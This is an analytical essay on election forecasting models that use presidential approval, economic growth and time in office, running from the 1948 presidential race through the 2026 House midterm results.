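Ratings from just before the election separate winners from losers better. Brookings' *Presidential job approval*, written before the 2020 election, reports that every president at 50 percent or more in Gallup's final survey won and that none below 48 did. This omits Truman, who won in 1948 although his last reading before the election was 40 percent, in June. The American Presidency Project notes Truman as an exception but puts every other winner above 50 percent, while Gallup's list has Bush at 48 in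 the last poll before he won in 2004.

Apart from Truman, the lowest final rating for a winner is Bush's 48 percent and the highest for a loser is Trump's 46. A cutoff of 47 fits the record better than one of 50, but it depends on just two presidents, and the two-point gap between their ratings is within the sampling error of a single poll.

Some analysts put the threshold at zero net approval instead. *Presidential Popularity* (2020), a note on Republican strategist Karl Rove's website, argues from FiveThirtyEight's figures that in seventy years only Truman had won with negative net approval on election day, at −5.9. Zero net approval usually means an approval rating a few points below 50, so this version of the rule fits the results better, but it is based on the same small number of close cases.

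On the fitted line, the chance that the president's party wins the popular vote rises gradually with the president's June approval, with no cutoff that guarantees a win or a loss. The chance is about even at 42 percent approval. At 50 percent, the party's forecast vote share is 52.6 percent and its chance of winning is about 79 percent. The chance reaches 90 percent at about 55 percent approval.

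### The elections furthest from the line

Three elections, 1972, 1984 and 1960, account for 65 percent of the squared residuals. Any explanation of a residual has to involve something that the June rating did not capture. Ford's pardon of Nixon, for example, was very unpopular, but Ford's 45 percent approval in June 1976 already reflected that. The pardon can explain his shortfall of 1.9 points only if it also lost him votes among people who approved of his performance.

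Nixon won 7.2 points more than the line predicts in 1972, and Reagan won 5.6 points more in 1984. Both men's approval rose after June. Reagan's went from 53 percent to 58 by late October, and Nixon's went from 56 to 62, although Nixon's later poll came just after the election and may include some goodwill toward the winner. The line adds 0.336 points of vote share for each point of approval, so these gains explain about two points of each residual.

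The rest could be due to the economy, which grew at annual rates of 8.4 percent in the first half of 1972 and 7.4 percent in the first half of 1984, according to Campbell's table. It could equally be due to the opponents, George McGovern and Walter Mondale, who each carried a single state. Both explanations fit both elections, and we can't choose between them using the approval data.

Truman finished 3.1 points above the line in 1948, perhaps also because his approval recovered late in the campaign. Gallup did not ask about approval again until January 1949, when it found 69 percent, so it is unclear how much of that rise came before the vote.

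The largest shortfall was Nixon's in 1960, at 5.1 points, followed by Gore's in 2000, at 4.0. Later approval polls don't help explain these shortfalls. Eisenhower's rating was 57 percent at the start of July 1960 and 58 in late October, and Clinton's was 55 percent in June 2000 and 57 in late October. A weak economy may have hurt Nixon, since output shrank in the second quarter of 1960, but output grew at a rate of 6.3 percent in the same quarter of 2000. Nixon and Gore were both vice presidents running to succeed popular presidents.

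Part of the 1960 residual may be due to one poll. Gallup put Eisenhower's approval at 57 percent on June 30–July 5, 49 percent on July 16–21 and 63 percent on July 30–August 4. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen eight points and risen fourteen within a month, so the middle reading looks like an outlier. The UMBC data use that reading, and Campbell also puts approval in the upper 40s as Nixon entered the campaign.

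Using 49 instead of 57 for Eisenhower's approval halves the 1960 residual, to −2.5 points. It also raises R² for all 20 elections from 0.66 to 0.71 and cuts the residual standard deviation from 3.05 to 2.85. With Eisenhower at 49, Campbell could write that every candidate whose party had July approval above 50 percent won most of the two-party vote. At 57, Nixon would have been an exception, because he fell a tenth of a point short of half the two-party vote.

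### When the president is not running

If approval carried over fully to a successor, the same line would fit both kinds of election. Fitting them separately gives the following.

| Elections | Number | Intercept | Slope | 95% range for slope | R² | Residual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 35.8 | 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.66 | 3.05 |
| President running | 12 | 34.8 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.53 | 0.72 | 3.23 |
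| Successor running | 8 | 41.1 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.51 | 2.15 |

The slope for successors is about half the slope for presidents, which suggests that half of the effect of approval carries over. But the range for successors extends from no effect to slightly more than the estimate for presidents. If the true slopes were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. Replacing a single reading, Eisenhower's 57, with the doubtful 49 raises the successors' slope by about a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.23.

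The gap between the two lines matters mainly when the outgoing president is popular. At 55 percent approval, the line for presidents predicts 55.2 percent of the vote and the line for successors predicts 51.5 percent; Gore got 50.3 percent. At 38 percent approval, the lines are only 0.6 points apart, so a forecaster in 2024 would have predicted nearly the same vote share for Biden as for Harris.

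The individual elections suggest that successors inherit more of the blame than of the credit, though there are only six of them. Adlai Stevenson in 1952 and John McCain in 2008 followed presidents with approval of 32 and 28 percent, and both lost badly. Richard Nixon in 1960, Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016 followed presidents with approval above 50 percent, but none of them won the White House. Gore and Clinton won the popular vote, and Nixon narrowly lost it. The only successor who won the presidency was George H. W. Bush in 1988, who followed a president with 48 percent approval.

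Abramowitz considers an election largely a referendum on the president when the president is running, and writes that approval matters in other elections "but not nearly as much". Campbell's correlations are consistent with this, at .82 for all 15 elections and .87 for those with the president running. However, a higher correlation doesn't mean smaller errors, and the residuals in the table are larger for presidents (3.23 points) than for successors (2.15 points). Approval accounts for a larger share of the variation when presidents run because their vote shares vary more, from 44.7 to 61.8 percent, compared with 44.6 to 53.9 percent for successors.

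More careful fitting also cannot show whether successors do worse than approval predicts because they inherit only part of the president's popularity or because voters tire of a party after eight years. Seven of the eight successors in the table were seeking at least a third straight term for their party. Harris is the only one whose party had held the White House for a single term, so only one election can help separate the two explanations.

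After Harris replaced Biden, Abramowitz (2024), in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election*, entered Biden's net approval of −18 as if he were still the candidate, and also gave Harris the usual advantage of a party seeking a second term. Abramowitz acknowledged that the candidate who gets this advantage is usually the sitting president. The table is consistent with Abramowitz's treatment of Biden's approval but provides very little support for it. If the true difference in slopes is as large as the estimate, establishing it would take about twice as many elections as the table contains, or roughly another 80 years.

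### Abramowitz's 2020 model

In 2020 Abramowitz forecast from approval alone instead of using the usual three-predictor model. In an August article for the University of Virginia's Center for Politics (2020), he gave two reasons for dropping the other predictors.

The first was the pandemic. Output had fallen at an annual rate of 33 percent in the second quarter, but voters did not seem to blame Trump for a recession that governments had brought on to slow the virus. In Abramowitz's 2016 version of the model, each point of growth added just over half a point to the predicted vote share, so entering −33 would have cut the forecast by about 17 points. The second was partisanship, because Abramowitz expected fewer voters to cross party lines to give a first-term president another four years.

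To show that approval already reflected the pandemic, Abramowitz compared Trump's ratings in 40 national polls from April to mid-July. A one-point change in net approval of Trump's handling of the pandemic was associated with a 0.72-point change in his overall net approval. Ratings of his handling of the economy made no difference to overall approval once the pandemic ratings were included. Because those polls cover less than four months, they are weak evidence of how the economy affects approval in ordinary times.

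The model also replaced the popular vote with electoral votes, because two of the previous five elections had gone to the popular-vote loser. And it used only elections with the president running, 11 of them from 1948 to 2012. From the coefficients Abramowitz reports, the equation is

electoral votes = 290 + 4.7 × net approval in late June

From Trump's net approval of −15, the model predicted 219 of 538 electoral votes, 51 short of the 270 needed to win. (Trump won 232.) The standard error was about 92 electoral votes, so the shortfall was 0.55 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, that gives about a 29 percent chance of winning, which Abramowitz rounded to 30.

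Abramowitz fitted a second equation to net approval in late October:

electoral votes = 262 + 5.6 × net approval in late October

The October equation had a smaller standard error, about 69 electoral votes, and adjusted R² rose from .64 to .82. If Trump's net approval were still −15 in October, the forecast would fall to 177 electoral votes and his chance of winning to 9 percent. The 9 percent is slightly too low because the equation is based on only ten elections (1948 has no October reading). A t distribution gives about 11 percent, and allowing for error in the fitted line would raise it further.

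The June equation predicts an evenly split vote at a net approval of about −4, and the October equation at just above zero. This makes sense because a president who is slightly unpopular in June still has time to recover. Six of the ten presidents in Abramowitz's October data gained net approval between June and October, by just under seven points on average. Only Nixon, in 1972, gained ten points or more.

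Forecasting electoral votes answers the question most people care about, but it doesn't make the forecast more precise. For presidents seeking reelection, the slope of 0.37 equals about 0.19 points of vote share per point of net approval. Abramowitz's 4.7 electoral votes per point of net approval therefore equal roughly 25 electoral votes per point of vote share. At that rate, a standard error of 92 electoral votes equals about 3.6 points of the popular vote, no better than the 3.2 points in the table.

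A straight line also fits electoral votes less well than vote shares, because a candidate winning in a landslide has few states left to gain. Johnson's net approval on election day in 1964 was +59, according to *Presidential Popularity*. At that level the October equation predicts 592 electoral votes, 54 more than exist. This did not affect the forecast for Trump, whose net approval was never near that high. But the landslides of 1956, 1964, 1972 and 1984 make up more than a third of the elections used to fit the June equation, and they help set the slope that produced the forecast.

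## Adding the economy and time in office

The largest residuals from the line fitted to June approval ratings were in 1972 and 1984, when the economy was booming, and in 1960 and 2000, when the president's party was seeking a third straight term. Forecasters have therefore added economic growth, time in office or both. Of the 13 models in a 2012 special issue of the journal *PS*, 11 used the economy, most often its growth rate, according to Kayser (2015).

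### What another predictor costs

Time in office is the easiest predictor to add because it needs no new data. Give each election since 1948 a 1 if the president's party was finishing its first term in the White House and a 0 if it had been there longer. Ten of the 20 elections fall in each group. Least squares then gives

vote share = 36.1 + 0.31 × approval rating + 2.3 × first term

At the same approval rating, a party seeking a second term does 2.3 points better than one seeking a third or later term. R² rises from 0.66 to 0.71, and the residual standard deviation falls from 3.05 points to 2.90.

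Forecasts improve by less than this suggests, because they now depend on three estimated numbers instead of two. Averaged over the elections in the data, errors in those estimates add σ²(k + 1)/n to the variance of a forecast, where σ is the standard deviation of the true residuals, k is the number of predictors and n is the number of elections. With 20 elections, each new predictor adds a twentieth of σ², even if it is useless. Here the added variance nearly cancels the gain from the closer fit. At average approval, the 95 percent prediction interval narrows from 6.6 points either way to 6.4.

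The predictors also overlap. Presidents whose parties were in their first term had an average June approval of 51 percent, compared with 43 percent for the others, which makes it hard to separate the effect of popularity from that of time in office. With twenty elections, the 95 percent range for the first-term bonus runs from −0.6 to 5.2 points, which includes zero.

Many forecasters report adjusted R², which penalizes extra predictors only lightly. It rises whenever a new coefficient is larger than its standard error, while the usual significance test requires a coefficient about twice its standard error. The first-term coefficient is 1.7 times its standard error, so it fails the usual test but still raises adjusted R² from 0.64 to 0.68.

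### The Time for Change model

Abramowitz combines the first-term bonus with approval and growth. Net approval comes from late June. Growth is the annualized change in real gross domestic product (GDP), the country's output adjusted for inflation, in the second quarter of the election year. The first-term variable is 1 or 0, as above. Abramowitz re-estimates the coefficients from time to time, and an earlier version of the equation is

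vote share = 47.3 + 0.107 × net approval + 0.541 × growth + 4.4 × first term

In 2024, Biden's net approval was −18, growth was 2.8 percent and the Democrats had held the White House for one term.

| Step | Calculation | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 47.30 | 47.30 |
| Net approval | 0.107 × (−18) = −1.93 | 45.37 |
| Growth | 0.541 × 2.8 = +1.51 | 46.89 |
| First term | 4.4 × 1 = +4.40 | 51.29 |

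The forecast is 51.3 percent of the two-party vote for Harris and 48.7 percent for Trump, a lead of 2.6 points. Abramowitz's published forecast for 2024 had the same lead, although its coefficients were estimated from the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016. Abramowitz left out 2020 because of the pandemic recession. In that version, the first-term bonus was almost 8 points of margin, or just under 4 points of vote share.

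The equation predicted a Democratic win only because of the bonus. Harris's predicted share is 46.9 percent without the bonus and 49.1 percent with half of it, close to the 49.3 percent she received. The bonus usually goes to a sitting president, so past elections gave little guidance on how much of it Harris should get.

Forecasters also disagree about whether time in office matters once a model includes approval. *Long-Range State-Level 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* calls the penalty after two terms well documented. Abramowitz's count supports this, since the president's party won seven of nine elections after a single term and two of ten after a longer stay. The contrast is weaker in the popular vote because Gore and Hillary Clinton both won it, which raises the second figure to four of ten. In the model with only June approval and the first-term variable, adding the defeats of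 2020 and 2024 to the elections through 2016 lowers the first-term bonus from 2.9 points to 2.3.

### The Political Economy model

Tien and Lewis-Beck (2024), in *The Political Economy Model*, use only approval and growth:

vote share = 37.6 + 0.28 × July approval rating + 0.78 × growth

Approval comes from Gallup's first poll in July. Growth is the change in real gross national product (GNP) from the last quarter of the previous year to the second quarter of the election year, not converted to an annual rate. GNP resembles GDP but includes Americans' income from abroad. The model fits the 19 elections from 1948 to 2020 with an R² of 0.75 and a residual standard deviation of 2.76 points.

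The growth coefficient is 2.14 times its standard error. By that ratio, approval alone would have an R² of 0.68 and a residual standard deviation of 3.04 in the same data. Adding growth therefore reduces the typical residual by a little over a quarter of a point. Growth ranged from −1.38 to 4.18 percent before 2020, which corresponds to 4.3 points of vote share. June approval ratings have ranged from 28 to 74 percent, which corresponds to 13 points of vote share at 0.28 per point of approval.

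Adding economic growth improves the predictions for some of the elections that approval alone predicts badly, but not for others. In a leave-one-out test, the line based on June approval underestimates Nixon's 1972 vote by 7.8 points and Reagan's 1984 vote by 6.0. Tien and Lewis-Beck's model reduces these errors to 6.1 and 4.2. But it overestimates Gore's 2000 vote by 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the approval line, because the strong economy raises a prediction that Clinton's popularity had already made too high.

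Tien and Lewis-Beck also tried replacing growth with changes in unemployment, inflation or disposable income, which lowered R² to 0.70 and left the 2024 forecast between 47.8 and 48.5 percent. The best-fitting version, with an R² of 0.86, included a score for how close the candidate was to the president. The score was 1 for an elected president seeking reelection or a candidate united with a president who had left early, 0 for a candidate with tolerable relations with the president, and −1 for a candidate who was not united with the president.

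The improvement from that score is hard to trust. The three elections scored −1 were 1952, 1960 and 2000, and in all three the president's party did worse than expected from his approval rating, especially in 1960 and 2000. Someone who already knows that Gore underperformed may find it easier to conclude that he and Clinton were not united, so a score like this can fit past errors without improving new forecasts.

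### Saeki's limit on growth

The 2020 collapse in output, which led Abramowitz to forecast from approval alone that year, is a problem for any linear model based on growth. Saeki (2024), in *Forecasting Popular Vote and Electoral College Vote Results*, argues that elections never swing as far as such a model would predict, because about 60 percent of the electorate are partisans and roughly 90 percent of them vote for their own party. Ellis and Ura (2025), in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020*, report that polarization weakens the link between the economy and the vote.

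Saeki therefore counts any growth above 5 percent as 5 and any fall below −5 percent as −5. For the 19 elections from 1948 to 2020, the equation is

vote share = 39.6 + 0.247 × approval rating + 0.767 × capped growth + 0.191 × change in party identification

Approval is Gallup's rating for June or a nearby month, and growth is the annualized second-quarter rate. The last variable is the four-year change in the percentage of voters who identify with the president's party, not counting independents who lean toward a party. The percentage identifying as Democrats fell from 32 in 2020 to 30 in 2024, which lowers the forecast by 0.4 points. The variable's coefficient is only about one and a half times its standard error.

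Without the cap, the growth coefficient is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.083, so the data show no clear effect. With the cap, the coefficient is 0.767, more than three times its standard error, and R² rises from 0.74 to 0.84. The cap changes only the 1972, 1980, 1984 and 2020 elections. Some limit is reasonable, but the case for setting it at 5 percent is weak. Saeki chose that level partly because it reduced the standard deviation of growth, but a tighter cap would always reduce it further.

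For 2024, Saeki entered growth of 5.2 percent, capped at 5, while Abramowitz used 2.8 percent. The higher figure appears to be growth before adjusting for inflation. The figures for past elections must be adjusted, because they exceed 5 percent only in 1972 and 1984, and unadjusted growth was above that in many other election years. With growth of 2.8 percent, Saeki's forecast for Harris would fall from 52.4 percent to 50.7.

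### Approval and the party's standing

Algara and colleagues leave growth out of their main model and pair approval with the standing of the president's party, measured by its share on the generic ballot. They estimate both for each quarter since 1937 by combining thousands of poll results with different wordings, and use the figures for July to September of the election year. They list the coefficients in *A Supporting Appendix for “Forecasting Partisan Collective Accountability”*. Together with the published forecasts, these imply an equation of roughly

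vote share = 15.5 + 0.54 × approval rating + 0.19 × generic ballot share

for the 21 elections from 1940 to 2020. The generic ballot coefficient has a standard error of 0.27, so it could easily be zero.

Algara and colleagues' approval coefficient is larger than those in the other models mainly because combining the polls smooths out extreme ratings. Their approval measure has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points across presidential elections, compared with 12.4 for Gallup's June ratings. A one-standard-deviation difference corresponds to about four points of vote share on either scale. For 2024, though, they used an ordinary FiveThirtyEight polling average, which may not match the smoothed scale.

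A larger model added the president's party, its time in power, economic growth and unemployment. This meant estimating seven coefficients from only 21 elections. The approval coefficient fell to 0.46, and its standard error rose from 0.09 to 0.13. R² increased from 0.66 to 0.74, but adjusted R² rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

Algara and colleagues forecast 47.2 percent for Harris, with a 95 percent interval from 45.2 to 49.2 that covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line. Their adjusted R² implies a residual standard deviation of 3.1 points, and including it gives a prediction interval from about 40 to 54 percent. Tien and Lewis-Beck's published interval, from 43.5 to 54.5, has a more realistic width. But its midpoint is 49.0 rather than their forecast of 48.1, and their reported standard error implies a range from 42.2 to 53.9.

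| Model | Approval entered | Growth entered (%) | Other predictor | Forecast for Harris (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowitz | −18 (net) | 2.8 | First term | 51.3 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 36 | 0.48 (half-year) | None | 48.1 |
| Saeki | 38 | 5 (capped) | Party identification, −2 | 52.4 |
| Algara and colleagues | 41 | None | Generic ballot, 50.6 | 47.2 |

The forecasts differ by as much as five points, although every model started from an unpopular president. Saeki's growth figure and Abramowitz's first-term bonus account for much of the difference. If Saeki's equation used real growth and Abramowitz's used half the bonus, the four forecasts would range from 47.2 to 50.7 percent.

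### The case for leaving approval out

Two of the best-known forecasting equations do not use approval. Ray Fair, a Yale economist, has forecast elections since the 1970s from three economic variables: growth in output per head over the first three quarters of the election year, inflation over the 15 quarters before the election, and the number of those 15 quarters in which output per head grew at an annual rate above 3.2 percent. According to PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation*, the equation also allows for an incumbent's advantage, voters' wish for change after two terms and a slight Republican edge.

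The other is the "Bread and Peace" equation. Hibbs (2007), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, estimates it from the 14 elections between 1952 and 2004:

vote share = 46.2 + 3.61 × income growth − 0.307 × military deaths

Income growth is the weighted average annual growth of real disposable income per head over the whole term. Each quarter counts 0.914 times as much as the next, so growth a year earlier counts about 70 percent as much. Deaths are measured in thousands and include only those in American military interventions that Hibbs classes as unprovoked. The residual standard deviation is 2.42 points, slightly smaller than in Tien and Lewis-Beck's model, though the two models use different sets of elections.

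Hibbs objects to using approval because it is partly a result of the conditions that decide elections. He writes that such attitudes "supply no insight into the ultimate causes of voting behavior". There is good evidence that approval and votes share economic causes. In *Economic Performance, Voting, and Political Support*, Chappell (1990) estimated an equation for each and found that both respond to growth and inflation. *No Bread, No Victory*, an article on the 2012 election, reports Hibbs's finding that his income and war variables account for almost half the variation in approval.

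Approval can also nearly amount to a voting intention. Someone who tells a pollster in September that the president is doing a good job has often already decided to vote for the president. A model using that answer may predict the vote well without explaining why the voter is satisfied. This objection applies more strongly to the late-summer ratings in Algara and colleagues' model than to Abramowitz's June figure.

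Leaving approval out also let Fair publish a first forecast for 2024 in November 2022, using economic predictions from his own model of the American economy. No one could know Biden's 2024 approval rating that early. However, errors in the economic predictions pass into the vote forecast.

### The case for keeping it

The usual defense of including approval is that a predictor needs to correlate with the vote but doesn't need to cause it. Hibbs accepts much of this argument and describes his Bread and Peace equation as a way to explain elections rather than to predict them as accurately as possible. For forecasting, approval is useful if it contains information about the vote that the other predictors lack.

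Hibbs's variables leave more than half the variation in approval unexplained, and some of that variation reflects things that matter to voters. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *The economy and the presidential vote*, include approval or polls of voting intention to represent such noneconomic influences. Sides and Vavreck (2012), in *The Hand You're Dealt*, found that Barack Obama, for example, was more popular in his first term than the economy predicted. They attributed this to unusually loyal Democrats, Obama's personal appeal and the many voters who still blamed George W. Bush for the recession. Growth figures don't measure these influences, and Sides and Vavreck estimate that GDP growth explains about 40 percent of the variation in presidential results.

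Gordon (2024), in *How Do Electoral Votes, Presidential Approval, and Consumer Sentiment Respond*, tested approval and economic predictors together on electoral votes in the 17 elections from 1956 to 2020. Adding growth and excess inflation to approval reduced the average error from 71 electoral votes to 55. Excess inflation is average inflation over the latest 14 quarters minus the average four years earlier. Removing approval from the combined equation made the fit substantially worse, so both kinds of predictor contributed, at least in-sample.

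The economic variables helped most in 1984, when Reagan's approval was close to average. Gordon's equation attributes 168 of Reagan's electoral votes to rapid growth and falling inflation, but it underestimates Nixon's 1972 total by 146. A strong economy therefore explains Reagan's landslide better than Nixon's.

Gordon also finds that most of the variation in approval has noneconomic causes. Approval can add less to a forecast than this finding suggests, because the effects of several of those causes fade by election day. Presidents get a honeymoon boost of about ten points in their first year, and the surges after the Gulf War and September 11 did not last until the next presidential election.

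An equation without approval has to estimate the effects of events such as wars from very few elections. In the Bread and Peace equation, deaths in Korea reduced the Democrats' vote share by about nine points in 1952, and deaths in Vietnam reduced it by about the same amount in 1968. The only other elections with any deaths counted, 1976 and 2004, had too few to matter much. Hibbs also had to assume that voters don't blame a new president for an inherited war until after a full term. He chose this rule by trying alternatives in the regression.

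### Why the growth coefficient shrinks

Adding approval to an equation usually shrinks the growth coefficient. *The Influence of the Economy on Elections (2024)*, a student exercise, predicts the vote from second-quarter growth alone and finds a coefficient of 0.27 for 1948 to 2020. Saeki's uncapped equation, which includes approval and party identification, has a coefficient of 0.11, so the effect of growth, taken at face value, is less than half as large.

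The arithmetic behind such a drop is simple. Suppose growth raises the vote partly by improving opinion of the president and partly in other ways. For equations fitted to the same elections,

growth coefficient without opinion = growth coefficient with opinion + (opinion coefficient × effect of growth on opinion)

The product in brackets is the part of growth's effect on the vote that works through public opinion. If the equation includes a poll figure, that figure captures this part, and the growth coefficient measures only the rest.

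*Economic and Politics and Electoral Preferences*, an appendix to Erikson and Wlezien's 2020 forecast, is the best worked example, though it uses polls of voting intention instead of approval. Its growth measure is the average rise in leading economic indicators from the start of the term to March of the election year, with recent quarters weighted most. Its time-in-office variable is 1 if the president's party has held the White House for eight years or more.

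| Polls in the equation | Growth coefficient | Eight years or more in office |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.68 | −3.80 |
| January–March | 10.50 | −1.71 |
| April–June | 9.14 | −1.77 |
| July–September | 6.33 | +0.12 |
| October–November | 5.24 | +0.06 |

In the last row, each point in the polls is associated with 0.55 points of vote share, and each unit of growth with 9.83 points in the polls. Growth's effect through the polls is therefore 0.55 × 9.83, or 5.4. Adding the remaining 5.24 gives the original 10.68, apart from rounding. The penalty for a long stay in office disappears in the same way, because by late summer the polls already reflect voters' desire for change. This may also be why Saeki found no significant effect for second-term presidencies when he included approval.

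The economy therefore matters just as much to voters when the equation includes approval. The smaller growth coefficient measures only how much better a party does with stronger growth if its president is equally popular. If two presidents both have 45 percent approval and one has a much stronger economy, that president must be losing support for some other reason, such as a scandal or a war. If that reason also reduces the party's vote beyond its effect on approval, the growth coefficient will be too small.

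Saeki's growth coefficient is 0.11, much smaller than those in other models. The unusual growth figure for 2020 accounts for far more of this difference than approval does. With growth capped, the coefficient is 0.767, even though approval is still in the equation.

### Presidents and parties

Algara and colleagues find that approval alone accounts for 65 percent of the variation in the presidential vote, and the generic ballot alone for only 3 percent. The pattern reverses in congressional elections. Approval accounts for 2 percent of the variation in the number of House seats the president's party wins, and the generic ballot for 66 percent. For the Senate, the figures are 3 percent for approval and 48 percent for the generic ballot. They conclude that voters judge the president in presidential elections and the parties in congressional ones.

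The presidential half of this finding agrees with the other models. The congressional half is less secure evidence that presidents don't matter, because approval can affect Congress through the generic ballot. In their quarterly data, ten more points of approval are associated with about 1.3 more points on the generic ballot within the same administration. Each of those points is associated with about 9.6 House seats, so the indirect effect could be around 12 seats. Holding the generic ballot fixed removes that effect from the approval coefficient, just as controlling for polls of voting intention removes part of the effect of growth.

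Approval is not significant on its own in the House model either, but the estimate is very imprecise. Ten more points of approval go with 6.6 more seats, with a standard error of 7.4, so the true effect could be 12 seats or none. The model also predicts a party's total seats, which depend heavily on how strong the party already was. The Democrats won 277 House seats in 1978 under Carter, while the Republicans won only 192 in 1972, when Nixon won 61.8 percent of the vote. Such long-lasting differences between the parties make the effect of a president's popularity hard to detect. The effect may be easier to see in the number of seats a party gains or loses.

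## Forecasting the House vote at midterm elections

At a midterm, voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, but the president is not on the ballot. The national House vote is the sum of these local contests, and many candidates are sitting members with supporters of their own. Presidential approval should therefore matter less than it does in a presidential election.

The president's party lost ground in 20 of the 22 midterms from 1938 to 2022, according to Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections*, so the hard part is predicting how much it will lose.

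The November 3, 2026 midterm is the most recent test. A week after the vote, with 116 million ballots counted, Democrats led by 13.5 points, the largest margin for either party since 1974, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). By December 5 the lead had grown to 14.2 points, with 67.2 million votes for Democrats and 50.3 million for Republicans. That gives Donald Trump's party 42.8 percent of the two-party vote. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, counts 260 Democratic seats with two races uncalled, up from 215 in 2024. Republicans will have 173 to 175, down from 220.

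### Tufte's equation for the vote

Tufte compared each midterm vote with the party's normal vote, meaning its average share of the two-party House vote over the previous eight elections. This allows for the Democrats' long-standing lead in House votes. The equation is

vote share − normal vote = −11.1 + 0.133 × approval rating + 0.035 × income change

Income change is the rise in real disposable income per person during the year before the election, in 1958 dollars. An approval rating 10 points higher is associated with 1.3 more points of vote share, and an income change $100 larger is associated with 3.5 more points. The approval slope is about 40 percent of the 0.336 slope in the line for presidential elections, which is based on June ratings.

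The large negative intercept represents the usual midterm loss. The president's party needs the president to have 83 percent approval to reach its normal vote if incomes do not grow, and 57 percent if they grow by $100.

Tufte's equation had an R² of 0.91, but he estimated its three parameters from only eight midterms (he left out the wartime one of 1942), so later midterms are a better test. In September 2026 Trump's approval was probably about 36 percent on Gallup's scale, and incomes had barely grown. With those figures, the equation, now more than fifty years old, puts the Republicans 6.3 points below their normal vote, which was about half (their average over the previous eight elections). The prediction is therefore about 44 percent, a little over a point too high.

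The forecast is much less accurate for 2022. Joe Biden's approval was 40 percent, which puts the Democrats at about 45 percent of the vote, but they won 48.6 percent. Including that year's fall in real incomes would make the error larger.

### Predicting seats directly

Control of the House depends on seats, so most midterm forecasters skip the vote and predict the seats the president's party will gain or lose. The simplest version uses approval alone. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies lists the seat changes, and Gallup's last rating before each midterm supplies the approval figures. For the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, least squares gives approximately

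seat change = −82.5 + 1.15 × approval rating

On average, the president's party does 11 to 12 seats better in the House for every ten additional points of approval. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of about 0.3 to 2.0 seats per point. R² is 0.32, less than half the figure for presidential elections.

The average loss over these midterms was 25 seats. Predicting that loss every time would have given a typical error of 21 seats. Using approval reduces the error to 18 seats, an improvement of about 15 percent, compared with 40 percent for the presidential vote.

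At 36 percent approval, the line predicts a loss of 41 seats, and the Republicans lost between 45 and 47. But the 95 percent prediction interval runs from a loss of 1 seat to a loss of 81, so almost any loss by the president's party would have fallen within it.

Forecasters usually add income growth and the number of seats the party already holds. In May 2026 the political scientist Seth Masket used both with approval to forecast a Democratic gain of 46 seats, as quoted in Political Wire's *Economic fundamentals point to big blue wave* (2026). Masket's equation, based on the 19 midterms from 1950 to 2022, is

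seat change = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval rating − 0.2 × seats held

Income growth is the percentage change in real disposable income per head from the second quarter of the previous year to the first quarter of the election year. It was 0.4 percent. The Republicans held 218 seats, and an approval rating of 38 percent reproduces the forecast:

| Step | Calculation | Running total (seats) |
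|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −49.9 | −49.9 |
| Income growth | 5.3 × 0.4 = +2.1 | −47.8 |
| Approval | 1.2 × 38 = +45.6 | −2.2 |
| Seats held | −0.2 × 218 = −43.6 | −45.8 |

The last term measures exposure, or how many seats the party already holds. A party that has just done well holds many districts that normally favor its opponents, and it loses these first when its support falls. Masket's equation predicts one more lost seat for every five extra seats the party holds before the election. The Democrats held 257 seats before the 2010 midterm and 222 before the 2022 midterm, so this term makes their predicted loss seven seats larger in 2010.

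Michael Lewis-Beck and Charles Tien model House seats with two predictors, the president's net approval in Gallup's polls and the change in disposable income over the previous six months. Michael Traugott reports in a post for the Center for Political Studies that in October 2025 they predicted a Republican loss of 28 seats in the 2026 midterms, and that by February 2026 the model implied a loss of 49.

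Traugott attributes the 21-seat drop to Trump's falling approval. At Masket's 1.2 seats per point, approval would have had to fall by more than 17 points in four months, and it did not. Either Lewis-Beck and Tien's model is much more sensitive to approval than Masket's figure implies, or weaker income growth also contributed. The model's usual forecast date is August, and the size of the winter swing is a good reason to give earlier forecasts little weight.

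### From votes to seats

Forecasting control of the House requires converting the national vote forecast into seats. The simplest method assumes a uniform swing, in which a party's vote share changes by the same amount in every district. A party that gains three points in vote share then wins every district it previously lost by less than six points, so the number of seats it gains depends on how many districts were that close.

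Two numbers describe how a party's share of the vote translates into House seats. The first is the vote share at which the party wins half the seats, which shows whether the districts favor either side. The second is the number of seats the party gains with each additional percentage point of the vote. Both change over time, so similar vote shares can produce very different seat totals.

| Midterm under a Republican president | Democratic lead in House vote (points) | Democratic seats |
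|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 7.8 | 267 |
| 2006 | 8.0 | 233 |
| 2018 | 8.6 | 235 |
| 2026 | 14.2 | 260–262 |

The Democrats did better with a 7.8-point lead in 1990 than with a 14.2-point lead in 2026. By 1990 they had controlled the House for decades and held many seats in districts that voted Republican for president. They gained few seats that year because they already had so many, and President George H. W. Bush's party lost only eight.

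District boundaries changed unusually often before the 2026 election because several states redrew them in the middle of the decade. About 190 days before the vote, The Economist judged the boundaries almost perfectly fair nationwide, though highly unfair within some states. New maps in Florida, Tennessee and Virginia followed. After adding them, Race to the WH's *The 2026 House Forecast* raised its estimate of the Republicans' chance of keeping the House from 18.9 percent on May 7 to 27.2 percent on May 13.

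Fisher (2026) reports in *US midterms 2026* that, by election day, two forecasting teams estimated that the Democrats needed a lead of about four points to win half the seats. Fisher also cites a *Washington Post* calculation that, if the Democrats won all the most competitive districts, they would have 235 seats under the 2024 boundaries and 223 after redistricting.

That figure may not hold in a landslide. To win more districts, a party has to spread its voters more thinly, which leaves some of its seats vulnerable to a large swing. The Argument forecast that the new Texas map would bring Republicans two additional seats instead of the five they had planned.

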